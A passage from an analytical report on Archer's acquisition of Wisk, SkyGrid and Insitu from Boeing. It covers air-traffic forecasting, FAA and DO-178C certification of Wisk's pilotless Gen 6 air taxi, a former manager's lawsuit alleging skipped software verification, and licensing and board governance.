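Archer says SkyGrid's software has calculated collision-free paths for more than 10,000 aircraft at once in a simulation of a large city. Ten thousand aircraft form nearly 50 million pairs, so the software must be good at ruling out pairs that will never come close. The result is evidence that SkyGrid can handle the computation. Real traffic is less predictable than a simulation, since pilots miss turns, aircraft lose radio contact, and helicopters turn up without filing a flight plan.

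ZEE and SkyGrid fit together best here, because SkyGrid's checks depend on knowing where aircraft will be, and ZEE forecasts what aircraft are likely to do, which may differ from their plans. If ZEE supplied 100 possible paths for each aircraft, SkyGrid's software could count the conflicts and look for a route that avoided most of them. Archer would first have to extend ZEE's forecasts to aircraft in the air, or at least show that they work there, because its August announcement concerned only aircraft on the ground.

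Archer wrote in August that SkyGrid's technology "is in use today", but it did not name any users. The phrase could refer to a paying customer or to a trial. A named customer that relied on the technology for daily operations would be stronger evidence for Archer's case than the simulation.

### Rules for automated traffic services

The FAA is responsible for keeping aircraft apart in most of the airspace where airliners fly, and good software alone does not entitle a private company to take over that work. SkyGrid can sell tools to the FAA or other countries' air traffic authorities, or offer services directly to drone and air taxi operators under rules the FAA sets.

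In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for the second kind of business. One part of the proposal, Part 108, would let companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without individual waivers. Another, Part 146, would require the FAA to certify the companies whose software helps keep those drones apart. Their services would include comparing flight plans before take-off and checking that drones follow them. The FAA had already begun to approve some such services case by case.

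The proposed rules apply to drones flying no higher than 400 feet with nobody on board. They could give SkyGrid a market in parcel deliveries and inspections, but they would not allow its software to keep pilotless air taxis apart from airliners. That would need further rules or specific FAA approval, including agreement on who is responsible when the software and a controller give conflicting instructions.

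The FAA would be a bigger customer. Archer points to about $20 billion that the US Department of Transportation has committed to modernising the airspace. The FAA has already equipped 96 towers with Surface Awareness Initiative technology, which shows controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground. ZEE would add a forecast of where they are going, so Archer has to persuade the FAA that the forecast is worth buying on top of equipment it already owns. The FAA also says the government plans to finish its new air traffic control system by the end of 2028, and with two years left, the agency may be reluctant to add a new kind of software.

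### The two million flight hours

In August, Boeing said the three businesses, with their nearly two million flight hours, were expected to bring "a deep autonomy foundation" to ZEE. Almost all of those hours are Insitu's, so any large gain from the data would have to come from Insitu.

Insitu's drones could have recorded flight logs of how the aircraft responded to controls, wind and faults, camera footage of ships, vehicles and terrain, and how crews changed routes or reacted when something went wrong. Little of this resembles the data ZEE uses now. A ScanEagle launches from a catapult and never taxis, so its flights provide ZEE with no data on taxiways. It also often flies over the sea or a combat zone, far from the civil airports whose radio calls ZEE transcribes.

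Insitu's total is also less impressive compared with ordinary air traffic. Archer says that more than 45,000 flights cross American airspace on a typical day. If they average two hours each, they add up to 90,000 flight hours a day and match Insitu's total in about three weeks. ADS-B gives Archer far more data than Insitu could, and the data is more relevant to learning how aircraft normally move.

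Insitu's records are more promising for Halo and Thunder, the aircraft that Archer is developing with Anduril. They could include flights in strong winds, landings on moving ships, and navigation when an enemy jams satellite signals, which civil data rarely covers. A few hundred such flights might be more useful than a million hours of uneventful circling. Logs of failures would be especially helpful, because engineers could replay them in a simulator to test how new software responds.

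This assumes that someone kept the data. Video at a moderate quality of 5 megabits a second uses 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so two million hours would fill about 4.5 petabytes. A large company could store that today, but Insitu has been flying drones for more than two decades, and its early crews had much less storage and no reason to think of training AI. The recordings that survive from those years come from older cameras and may lack the labels needed for training.

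Ownership of Insitu's recorded data is a bigger obstacle. The companies did not state who owns it in their announcement or the shareholder letter. For military work, ownership depends on each contract. Armed forces normally control the video from their own missions, even when a contractor's crew flies the drone. A manufacturer is more likely to hold engineering data, such as engine readings, from its own tests and from aircraft that customers return for repair. Insitu also has customers in 35 countries, and Archer may need separate permission from many of them.

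Some of the data will be secret, because surveillance video can reveal what a military was watching and how good its cameras are. Only people with security clearances can work with classified recordings, and only on approved computers, so Archer cannot simply copy them into the system that trains an iPad app.

American export law restricts some data that isn't secret. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about military equipment, which can include details of how a military drone performs. Showing such data to a foreign engineer in California generally counts as an export and needs a licence, unless the engineer is a permanent resident or has similar protected status. The rules may not cover ordinary video of the sea, but they could well cover a log of how a drone performs under jamming.

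It could also be hard to decide whether a model trained on restricted data is itself restricted. Archer wants to sell ZEE to governments and airlines around the world, so it has a strong reason to keep such data out of the main version. It will most likely end up with a separate military model trained on Insitu's data and a civil one trained on ADS-B and radio calls. That could be a good business, but it would weaken the claim that every part of the company contributes to a single platform.

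Archer's rivals can therefore also collect the data that Archer can use most freely. Insitu's data is much harder for rivals to get, but Archer may not be allowed to use most of it.

### Whether the parts make a platform

The businesses would form a platform in a useful sense if something from one measurably improved another's product. Archer could test this by training two versions of a model, one with Insitu's data and one without, and comparing them on the same task. It could also compare how many conflicts SkyGrid's software detects, and how many false alarms it raises, with and without ZEE's forecasts.

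The best-supported combination, ZEE with SkyGrid, is still a plan. Goldstein predicted its success before Archer owned SkyGrid, and it is too early to expect a finished product a few days after the closing. ForeFlight and Midwest agreed to use ZEE before Archer could have combined it with anything from Boeing. Their interest shows that ZEE has some value, but also that Archer did not need the purchase to find customers for it.

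The word "platform" also covers both AI that advises people and AI that controls an aircraft. When advice such as a transcript or a traffic forecast is wrong, a pilot or controller has a chance to notice, though people can come to trust software that is usually right and stop checking it. When software controls an aircraft with no pilot on board, there may be nobody who can correct a mistake in time.

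A model that forecasts flights well won't necessarily fly an aircraft well, either. ZEE learns what aircraft usually do, including their mistakes, and its forecast is correct if it matches what the aircraft does. Software that flies an aircraft has to choose what the aircraft should do, including in emergencies that hardly appear in past data. If 5% of aircraft miss a certain turn, a good forecasting model will include the missed turn in about 5 of every 100 futures it generates, but an autopilot that missed the turn that often would be dangerous.

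ZEE's forecasts could still help a pilotless aircraft by warning it that another aircraft is likely to cross its path. The onboard software would have to determine how much weight to give the warning, and keep the aircraft safe if the warning was wrong or never came. The evidence so far is about ZEE giving advice, so Archer cannot use it to show the FAA that Wisk's software can fly passengers safely.

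## Wisk's pilotless air taxi and the approval it still needs

Wisk's software has to do a harder task than ZEE's, because it must fly passengers with nobody on board who can take over. Wisk's current aircraft, Gen 6, cruises at about 120 knots (roughly 140 miles per hour) and has a range of 90 miles with reserves, according to the company's *Generation 6*.

### How Gen 6 would fly a trip

The fullest description is in *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which Boeing wrote with Wisk and other partners. It is a plan, and some details may have changed since.

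A trip begins when a fleet manager in an operations centre on the ground prepares a flight plan with the route, timing, expected battery use and places where the aircraft could land early. A supervisor checks the plan and, by accepting it, takes responsibility for the flight. Air traffic controllers clear the route as they do for other aircraft flying on instruments.

On board, a layer of software called the mission management system then follows the plan and changes the speed or path when necessary. A second layer, the vehicle management system, turns the first layer's instructions into commands for the flight controls and keeps the aircraft steady.

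Gen 6 has three flight computers that run in parallel and check one another by voting, according to Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works*. If two of them command 60% power from a motor and the third commands 90%, the system uses 60% and isolates the third computer. This works well when one computer breaks, but if all three run the same faulty program, they will produce the same wrong command. Wisk says it uses some "hardware and software dissimilarity" to reduce this risk, but doesn't explain how much.

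Pilots usually fly the last part of an approach by eye, so Wisk's pilotless aircraft also needs instrument guidance all the way to the ground. Wisk plans to fit it with spare GPS receivers and other sensors that would let the aircraft finish a flight if GPS failed completely.

Pilots also use their eyes to keep away from other aircraft. Gen 6 would do this with a "detect and avoid" system, which combines several sensors to cover all directions. Many aircraft broadcast their position by ADS-B, but some, including many gliders, do not. Wisk is testing radar on helicopters to find aircraft that don't broadcast, according to its *From Simulation to Sky*.

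The radar's range determines how long the software has to react. If Gen 6 and a light aircraft fly towards each other at 120 knots each, the gap closes by about 123 metres a second. Radar that detects the other aircraft at 4 kilometres gives the software 32 seconds before they meet. Moving 150 metres to one side takes about 9 seconds in a moderate turn, so the software has time to confirm the detection first. At 1 kilometre it would have only 8 seconds, which is too little even if it reacted at once. To avoid a collision, Gen 6 would turn without waiting for the supervisor's approval.

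Wisk has also planned for failures on board. It says Gen 6 can keep flying with two of its twelve propellers stopped. If more stop, the aircraft will head for one of the emergency landing sites along its route.

An aircraft that loses its radio link to the ground may otherwise be working perfectly. The software first tries to reconnect. If that fails, the aircraft transmits a code that warns controllers it has lost its link, and continues along the route they last approved. The supervisor contacts the controllers by another channel. Keeping to the approved route is safer than having the software choose a new one, because everyone knows what the aircraft should do next.

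### The supervisor on the ground

Boeing's document allows one supervisor to watch up to three aircraft at first, and more later. The supervisor talks to air traffic control and can change an aircraft's heading, altitude or destination, or order it to land. But the supervisor cannot fly it by remote control, according to Wisk's *You Have Questions, We Have Answers*. Onboard software checks every command from the ground, and Wisk says no available command can make the aircraft behave unsafely.

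Having one supervisor watch several aircraft at once is central to Wisk's business case, since one supervisor per aircraft would save little on the cost of a pilot. *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (Daleo, 2026) describes simulations of this arrangement at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the simulations used instrument routes around San Francisco Bay.

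Butterworth-Hayes, in *Wisk Aero's latest ConOps*, objected that the role of the human as the ultimate back-up was still unclear. Wisk seems to intend the software to be the back-up, while the human mostly handles changes of plan. If one aircraft has an emergency, the supervisor can hand the other two to colleagues. That works for a single fault, but a sudden storm or a GPS failure could affect every aircraft in the city at once, leaving no colleague free to help. The onboard software would then have to cope largely by itself, so the FAA has good reason to hold it to the strictest standard.

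### Fixed rules and machine learning

Wisk wrote in its answers to common questions that its aircraft "does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning." Wisk's *Autonomy, explained* describes the decision-making software as "logic-driven" and deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result.

Boeing's document fits this description. In normal flight, the software follows a fixed sequence of tasks. In an emergency, it chooses from options that engineers listed beforehand, such as landing sites the aircraft can still reach. The software also stabilises the aircraft without human involvement, but ordinary autopilots have done similar work for decades without machine learning.

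ACAS Xr, a collision-avoidance system that Boeing mentions, is a possible component that is harder to classify. Developers of this family of systems use a computer to work out good responses to a vast number of possible encounters, then store them in a table that the aircraft consults in flight. Some people would call this AI because a computer found the responses, but the table does not change in flight, and engineers can test it before anyone relies on it.

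Wisk said, when Boeing still owned it, that Gen 6 flies entirely on fixed rules. Archer could add learned software later, for example to recognise other aircraft in camera images. For now, the "physical AI" label fits Gen 6 only if AI includes hand-written rules. Archer did buy real autonomy with Wisk, but an investor who expects a flying version of a large AI model would be mistaken.

Wisk also says it builds on the technology behind more than 93% of the automated pilot functions on today's commercial flights. This is a reason to trust its autopilot and navigation, but the figure covers only work that aircraft already do automatically. Pilots still do work that is harder to automate, including judging unusual situations.

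### What Wisk has flown

Boeing counts more than 1,700 test flights across six generations of aircraft, but Gen 6 probably made very few of them. Wisk had earlier credited about 1,750 flights to the first five generations alone, according to AIN's *Wisk Aero Makes First Flight With Second Gen 6 eVTOL Aircraft Prototype* (2026). In 2017 one of those earlier aircraft, a single-seater, became the first eVTOL to transition to wing-borne flight and back with a pilot on board. The earlier generations had different designs, however, so their flights are weak evidence about Gen 6.

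Gen 6 took off vertically, hovered and made some stabilised manoeuvres on its first flight in December 2025, according to Wisk (2025). eVTOL Insights' *Wisk’s Flight Test Program Accelerates* reports that the second prototype followed on 1 May 2026. It hovered and performed "chirps", in which the flight control system makes the aircraft oscillate faster and faster. Engineers use chirps to map how an aircraft responds, according to DroneXL (2026). They need this before they can safely fly it faster.

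Wisk was aiming for Gen 6's first transition by the end of 2026, according to Ben Goldstein's Aviation Week article *Wisk Expands Gen 6 Flight Test Campaign With Second Aircraft*. Wisk does not appear to have announced one yet.

| Ability | What Wisk has reported |
|---|---|
| Vertical take-off and hover | Both Gen 6 prototypes have done this |
| Transition to wing-borne flight | Earlier aircraft have done this, and Gen 6 was due to try by the end of 2026 |
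| Detecting and avoiding other aircraft | Tests in simulation and on helicopters |
| Precise landing at a vertiport | Tests planned with a helicopter first, then Gen 6 |
| One supervisor for three aircraft | Simulation with NASA |
| Carrying passengers | Not yet |

The landing tests will be at Hollister, where Wisk opened a vertiport (a take-off and landing site for eVTOLs) on 29 October. A Bell 206 helicopter with a pilot on board will make basic take-offs and landings there until early 2027. Gen 6 tests are due to run in phases from late 2026 to early 2028, starting with hovering and moving on to harder manoeuvres, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026). Wisk also plans to practise landings without GPS and in poor visibility. Using a helicopter first is sensible because a pilot can take over if the new equipment fails.

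In March, Wisk's head of aircraft development told AIN that the two prototypes were "company conforming", which means Wisk built them without the extra oversight and paperwork the FAA requires. Flights in them help the engineers, but Wisk will probably have to repeat many of the tests on aircraft that the FAA has checked against the design.

Joby, one of Archer's rivals, has given a more striking demonstration of autonomy. In September, it flew an aircraft 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina without any control inputs from the safety pilot, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). But the safety pilot could still have stepped in to prevent an accident, so the flight did not test whether the aircraft would be safe without a pilot.

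### The 2030 target

When Kitty Hawk unveiled Cora, the fifth-generation aircraft, in 2018, it hoped to start an air taxi service in New Zealand in about three years, but the service never began. By September 2022, Wisk was giving no date for certification or commercial service, according to AIN (2022). The first version of its operating plan, published that month, described how uncrewed aircraft could join other US air traffic by 2030, according to Aviation Today (2022). The 2023 version set a target of passenger flights by the end of the decade, which Wisk still gave in 2026.

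Wisk has therefore kept roughly the same target for four years, which is better than many eVTOL companies have managed. But its schedule now has less slack. According to a former manager's lawsuit, Wisk planned Gen 6's first flight for May 2025, but it took place seven months later.

Midnight's progress gives a rough idea of how long the remaining work on Gen 6 could take. Midnight first flew in October 2023 and still has no type certificate more than three years later, and its first passenger flights have slipped to 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026). At the same pace, Gen 6 would reach Midnight's present position in early 2029. Wisk would then have less than two years to finish certification and prepare a service by the end of 2030, and regulators would have harder questions to settle because the aircraft has no pilot. Service could start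 in 2030 but looks more likely in the early 2030s, and it depends on Archer continuing to pay for the programme.

### What the FAA requires

Wisk needs a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an operating certificate for the company that runs the flights. It says it has started working toward the type certificate.

Some operating rules do not fit an aircraft like Gen 6. Pilots are legally required to watch for other aircraft and give way to them, and the FAA wrote those rules assuming the pilot would be on board. Wisk has to show that detect and avoid works at least as well as a pilot on board. The FAA also has to decide how many aircraft one supervisor may watch, and what training and legal responsibilities that person should have.

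On 22 October, the FAA released draft standards for vertiports, which it expects to finalize in summer 2027. It postponed guidance for sites that serve pilotless aircraft until it has done more research. Landing sites are a smaller problem than the aircraft, but Wisk cannot run a city service without them.

The federal pilot programme could let Gen 6 fly some commercial trips before type certification, and in April a Wisk executive did not rule out carrying passengers under the programme. Wisk has to satisfy the FAA about its software to get the type certificate.

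### How DO-178C works

DO-178C is the standard the FAA recognises for aviation software. It sets out the evidence developers need about how they specified, wrote and checked a program.

Regulators look at the development process because flight hours alone could never provide enough evidence. They expect an airliner to suffer a system failure that destroys it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A company would have to fly about three billion hours without such a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that standard. This is 1,500 times the flight hours Archer claims for Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid together.

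The first step is to work out the worst effect a software failure could have, which sets the software's assurance level. Higher levels have more objectives and require people other than the developers to check more of the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required test coverage | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a fatal crash | Every condition within every decision | 71 |
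| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | Every decision | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | Every statement | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a small inconvenience | None | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

Gen 6's vehicle management system would almost certainly need Level A, because a failure could kill everyone on board and no pilot could correct it.

Next, the developers write broad requirements for what the software must do, break them into detailed ones and then write the code. They also keep records linking each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. Engineers can use these links to find requirements that have no code, as well as code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

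The developers then test the program against its requirements, in small pieces and on the actual flight computer. Afterwards they measure coverage, the share of the code that ran during the tests.

Suppose the software must divert the aircraft if more than two propellers have stopped, or if the battery is low and the destination is far. One test that triggers a diversion runs the statement that diverts the aircraft, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the aircraft carries on. At Level A, the developers have to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which they can do with four tests.

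| Test | Battery low | Destination far | More than two propellers stopped | Diverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the battery, tests 1 and 3 only in the distance, and tests 3 and 4 only in the propellers. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, but a program that ignored the propellers would pass both.

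The developers also have to record and deal with defects. The FAA can approve software with some known defects if the company has assessed each one and shown it is acceptable.

### Why learned software fits the standard poorly

A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, often millions. No single number implements a requirement such as "give way to an aircraft on the right", so engineers cannot trace the network's behaviour in the way DO-178C calls for. The requirements are also hard to write, because nobody can list every pattern of pixels that counts as an aircraft. Developers instead rely on thousands of example pictures, which may leave out unusual aircraft or lighting conditions.

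Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests run, is also much less useful for a neural network. The network applies the same arithmetic to every picture, so one picture can run nearly every line of its code. The developers could report almost full coverage after a single test and know almost nothing about how the network handles the next picture.

Once training ends, a neural network can give the same output for the same input every time. But a slightly different input may give a very different output, and engineers have no reliable way to check all the possibilities. Retraining the network to fix one mistake can also introduce others.

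Supporters of learned software fairly point out that human pilots are unpredictable too. In Autonomy Global's *AI, Data and Discipline*, Charlton Evans, a certification consultant and former Harrier pilot whose experience includes the type certification of Insitu's ScanEagle, called the pilot the "most non-deterministic thing on airplanes today". But the FAA has long trained and tested pilots, and people can usually explain what they were trying to do. Regulators do not yet have an equally well-tested method for assessing learned software.

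One compromise is to have a simpler program with fixed rules check each action a learned program suggests, and take over if the action breaks a rule. The developers can then apply the strictest checks to the simpler program. It still needs a safe action to fall back on, and finding one may be the hardest part when the aircraft is low over a city with a draining battery.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes AI that developers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in service. The FAA prefers to start with lower-risk uses and build up experience. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods, so a company cannot get a neural network certified simply by following it.

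The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone into more detail. It divides AI into three levels: systems that assist people, work with people under their oversight, or act with much more independence. Its 2024 guidance covered machine learning at the first two levels, and in November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications for them. A network that flew an air taxi with no pilot would probably fall in the third level, where the agency has the most work left to do.

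Wisk's use of fixed rules therefore gives it a more realistic route to approval. It also limits what ZEE can add to Gen 6, because Wisk would lose one of its main advantages if a learned model operated the flight controls.

### The former manager's lawsuit

Fixed rules help with certification only if the company does the required checks. On 29 June 2026, Briahna O'Neill, who had led software integration for Gen 6's vehicle management system, sued Wisk and Boeing in Santa Clara County Superior Court. She alleges that Wisk fired her for reporting that it had skipped verification steps required by DO-178C. The Seattle Times first reported the suit, according to The Next Web's *Boeing’s autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (2026).

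AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026) gives the fullest account of her complaint. She alleges that the team behind the vehicle management system had done no unit testing (testing small parts of a program separately). By January 2025, she says, the system had about 1,200 known defects, compared with 12 to 15 in the ground control software her own team had built.

She proposed a longer testing schedule, but alleges that the chief technology officer would not authorise it and that another manager decided to cut testing to keep the first flight in May 2025. She filed a formal safety report on 19 March and spoke to the head of safety two days later. Wisk dismissed her on 31 March. Her manager cited "program delays" and an "environment that hinders collaboration".

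She also alleges that in April 2022 a Cora prototype nearly hit part of a hangar and, days later, ran off a runway. According to her complaint, Wisk's own investigators blamed schedule pressure and poor coordination, and warned that the company was getting used to breaking its own rules. She also alleges sex discrimination and retaliation connected with her pregnancy and maternity leave.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Wisk declined to comment, citing the litigation, and has not said whether it has fixed the software problems she describes. The court scheduled a case management conference for 2 December, the day after the sale closed. Judges use these hearings mainly to set a timetable, so this one is unlikely to have settled whether her claims are true. No news outlet appears to have reported the outcome.

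The 1,200 defects are hard to compare with those in her team's software, because the vehicle management system may be a much larger program and many of its defects may have been trivial. The alleged lack of unit testing would be more serious. Experimental aircraft can fly before their software meets all of DO-178C, so Wisk did not necessarily break FAA rules by flying the prototypes. But it would have to produce the missing evidence before certification, and tracing and testing are much harder after the code is written, especially if it is as disorganised as she alleges.

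The dispute now affects Archer too, because it owns Wisk. Archer said in its August filing that Boeing must compensate it for "certain other specified matters" but didn't list them, so it is unclear who would pay if O'Neill won. Damages for one former employee would probably be small for a company of Archer's size. Rewriting and retesting the flight software could cost far more and delay Gen 6 by years.

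### The Gen 6 exception in the purchase agreement

Archer could have refused to complete the purchase if the three businesses had suffered a Material Adverse Effect before closing. AIN found that, under the agreement, a crash, failure or defect involving the Gen 6 aircraft did not count as one.

If both prototypes had crashed in October and investigators had traced the cause to the flight software, Archer could not have withdrawn on those grounds and would still have owed Boeing the full payment. The exception stopped mattering on 1 December, when the sale closed and Archer took on the full risk.

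Boeing had good reason to want this clause, because crashes are a normal risk of testing new aircraft. Joby and the British developer Vertical Aerospace lost prototypes in 2022 and 2023 and carried on. Without the exception, one bad test flight might have ended a sale that also included Insitu. Archer accepted the clause, which suggests that it did not consider a working Gen 6 essential to the purchase, although it may have had little bargaining power.

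The exception also favored Boeing when combined with its right to withdraw if Archer's enterprise value fell too far. A serious Gen 6 crash might have driven down Archer's share price, because investors knew it was buying Wisk. Boeing could then have withdrawn from the sale because its own subsidiary's aircraft had crashed, while Archer would have had no right to withdraw over the crash.

### What Archer could use without Gen 6

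The best argument for buying Wisk is that much of its work does not depend on Gen 6. According to AIN, the companies described the flight-control computer, sensors and radar as suitable for both civil and defence certification. Wisk tests the autonomy equipment in a simulator, then on a bench with real flight computers, then on helicopters. Equipment that works on a helicopter has already moved from one aircraft to another, so moving it to Halo is a reasonable next step.

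Wisk's engineers also turn each test flight into thousands of simulated flights by changing the weather, visibility and traffic. Archer could use the same method to find situations that would be dangerous for Halo before it flies. Even if Gen 6 never carries a passenger, this could save Archer years compared with starting from nothing.

Halo is the best match because it will have no pilot, and much of its cargo and maritime work would involve the skills Wisk has been developing, such as following a route, avoiding traffic and landing precisely. Flying Halo without passengers would also put fewer people at risk, so Archer could gain experience with the software before asking the FAA to approve it for an air taxi.

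Thunder has more specialised needs. Archer and Anduril have promoted it for missions such as low-level attack, in which it may have to change course suddenly and avoid being seen. Wisk's software follows routes that people have planned in advance, and a radar that searches for other aircraft can reveal Thunder's position to an enemy. Wisk's flight-control computer would still be useful, as would its work on flying without GPS, since armies routinely jam satellite signals. Anduril may prefer its own software for the rest.

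AIN reported in December that Archer also expects the technology to speed up Midnight. This is the weakest part of the argument, at least before Midnight is certified, because adding a new flight computer during the final phase would force Archer to repeat tests and could delay approval. Wisk has warned that rivals who start with a pilot and switch to autonomy later will need "an entirely new aircraft design and certification process". Wisk had an interest in saying so as a competitor, but the warning now applies to Archer, its owner.

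Archer could make smaller improvements to Midnight after certification. For example, Wisk's radar could warn the pilot, who would stay in control, about aircraft that do not broadcast their position. That would improve safety and be much easier to approve than removing the pilot.

How much Archer can reuse also depends on the quality of Wisk's records. With good requirements, test results and traces, engineers could see which parts of the software suit another aircraft and which need changes. If O'Neill's allegations are true, the flight-control software may be the least reusable part, and the sensors, test equipment and engineers would account for more of Wisk's value. Archer plans Halo's first full-scale flight for late 2027, which will be an early chance to see how much of Wisk's technology Archer has used.

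## What Boeing keeps and how the companies will be combined

How much Archer gains from Wisk's technology also depends on who else may use it and whether the people who built it still work at Wisk. Both questions are unusually complicated because Archer and Wisk used to be opponents in court.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Wisk sued Archer in federal court in Northern California in April 2021. It alleged that an engineer who left for Archer had taken thousands of confidential files, and that Archer's two-seat demonstrator, Maker, copied a design Wisk had not yet made public.

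The engineer had downloaded about 4,977 files in late December 2019, around the time someone connected a USB device, according to Midpage's summary of *Wisk Aero LLC v. Archer Aviation Inc*. When Wisk's lawyers questioned the engineer under oath about some of this, the engineer invoked the constitutional right not to answer. Wisk still had to show that Archer had received and used the files.

The dispute over the design depended on dates. In its defence, Archer said Wisk had learned of Archer's design at a recruitment meeting held before Wisk filed its provisional patent application on 31 January 2020.

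Wisk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Archer from using the alleged secrets before a trial. Judge William Orrick refused in July 2021 because Wisk had "not shown a likelihood of success on the merits" (Head, 2021, *Archer prevails over Wisk in first round of trade secrets battle*). Wisk had seen Archer's engineering documents by then but still couldn't show that Archer had misused any particular secret. The judge also thought an injunction would essentially halt work on Archer's main product, according to Vertical's *Archer and Wisk continue towards trial in trade secrets dispute*.

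In his full opinion, *Wisk Aero LLC v. Archer Aviation Inc* (2021), Orrick also denied Archer's request to dismiss the case, because Wisk had plausibly alleged that Archer took at least some of its secrets. Both companies called the ruling a win.

Federal prosecutors decided in February 2023 not to charge the engineer. The companies settled that August, days before trial, so no court ruled on whether Archer had taken anything. Archer handed over just over 13 million shares with a nominal value of $73 million, according to AIN, and Boeing invested in Archer. At December's closing price, those shares would be worth about $46 million.

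The payment is poor evidence of guilt, because a young company facing a jury verdict that could cripple its only product has good reason to pay even if it did nothing wrong. The settlement also came with a technology agreement, so Archer was paying for more than an end to the dispute. Archer reported both as a single "technology agreement and dispute resolution expense" in its results for the third quarter of 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cost was for each.

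### What ownership adds to the 2023 agreement

The 2023 settlement made Wisk the exclusive provider of autonomy technology for "future variants" of Archer's aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Wisk Aero, Archer, and Boeing Reach Agreement To Settle Litigation* (2023). Boeing's investment was meant to support fitting that technology to the aircraft. Archer Aviation said in *Archer Accelerates Path to Market*, published at the time, that it was in a "unique position" to get autonomy technology from a leader in the field.

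The published wording is less favorable to Archer than that suggests. It limits which suppliers Archer can buy from, but it does not commit Wisk to any delivery date or price, or prevent Wisk from supplying Archer's rivals. The private contract may have given Archer better terms, but three years later Archer was assembling its own autonomy team for Halo, so either the arrangement had produced little or it did not cover that aircraft.

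As Wisk's owner, Archer can read and rewrite the company's code, which as a customer it could only ask Wisk to change. It can also put the software on any aircraft and decide which projects to stop. If it prefers Anduril's software for Thunder, it can use that without breaking an exclusive agreement. The purchase also removes the real risk that Boeing, which had little interest in continuing to fund Wisk, would close it.

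A better licence might have given Archer most of this without Wisk's payroll. Buying the company makes more sense if Archer wanted the engineers as well as the code, but it has now let many of them go.

### Boeing's licence

The companies agreed to sign a cross-licence at closing that lets each use certain technology from the other. Archer's August filing describes the licences as worldwide, with restrictions on how each side may use them. Boeing can put Wisk's core autonomy technology into its current and next-generation commercial and defence aircraft, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Archer Aviation to Acquire Boeing’s Wisk, SkyGrid and Insitu*.

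Archer did not attach the licence to the filing, so its most important terms are private, including whether Boeing may use the technology in an air taxi. If the restrictions rule that out, only Archer can use Wisk's work in air taxis, which are Archer's main market.

Another question is whether the licence covers improvements made after the closing. Suppose Archer rewrites Wisk's detect-and-avoid software in 2028 after a year of flying Halo. If the licence covers only what existed at the closing, Boeing will have only the older version. If it covers later versions, Archer will be paying for research that helps Boeing. The licence may also let Boeing pass the technology on to suppliers, which would matter because Boeing buys much of its flight equipment from other companies.

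It is equally unclear what Archer gets from Boeing. Access to Boeing's work on flight controls could save Archer a lot of time, but the filing refers only to "certain intellectual property", which might be very little.

Nothing published suggests that the licence stops Archer from using what it bought, but Archer does not have exclusive use of it. That should matter little in air taxis, since Boeing has just left the business, but it could matter more in defence. Boeing makes the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside fighters, and the Apache, the helicopter that Archer hopes Thunder will accompany. Boeing, which is Archer's largest shareholder, could use Wisk's technology to build a competitor to Thunder, or it could make Thunder much easier to sell by helping it work with the Apache.

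### Brian Yutko's seat on the board

Archer expanded its board from six directors to seven at the closing and gave the new seat to Yutko. According to secwatch.observer, his term runs until the 2029 annual meeting, and he has waived his director's pay. The agreement called for Boeing's director to join the group with the longest remaining term, so shareholders will not vote on him until that meeting.

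Boeing can nominate a director as long as it owns shares equal to at least 10% of the Class A shares that existed just before the closing. That is about 79 million shares, and Boeing received 155 million, so it could sell almost half of them and keep that right. The threshold is fixed, so it doesn't rise when Archer issues more shares. If Archer sold enough stock to bring the total to 1.07 billion shares, Boeing could keep that right with just over 7% of the company.

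Yutko can't block anything with one vote in seven, but he is likely to have more influence than his vote alone would give him. He ran Wisk for more than two years, including when it settled with Archer, and he knows its software and its problems far better than most outside directors would. Boeing's experience of certifying aircraft and selling them to governments could also help Archer, and Boeing's large shareholding in Archer gives it a financial reason to offer that help.

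Boeing's interests still differ from Archer's on several matters. The two companies could compete for the same military contracts. Archer may have to claim compensation from Boeing if the three businesses' accounts turn out worse than Boeing stated. O'Neill has sued both Wisk and Boeing, and the two may disagree about who should pay if she wins. Yutko was running Wisk when it dismissed her, so he could be a witness.

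Archer is a Delaware corporation, so its directors must by law act for the company and all its shareholders, even if one shareholder chose them. A director with a conflict of interest normally declares it, doesn't receive the relevant papers, and leaves the meeting for the discussion and vote. For a large transaction with Boeing, Archer could leave the decision to a committee of independent directors with their own lawyers. Companies also often set out in writing what directors may tell the shareholder that nominated them.

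These measures have limits here. The more often Yutko has to leave the room, the less Archer benefits from what he knows, and Boeing has a stake in many of the subjects he knows best. He also can't forget what he hears when he stays. His job at Boeing is to develop new commercial aircraft, so he may have to decide how much autonomy to put in them after hearing Archer's plans discussed.

American antitrust law also generally bars the same person from serving as a director or senior officer of two competing companies, with exceptions when the competing sales are small. This may not be a problem today, but it could become one if Thunder or Insitu's drones began to take significant business from Boeing.

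### The integration plan and the job cuts

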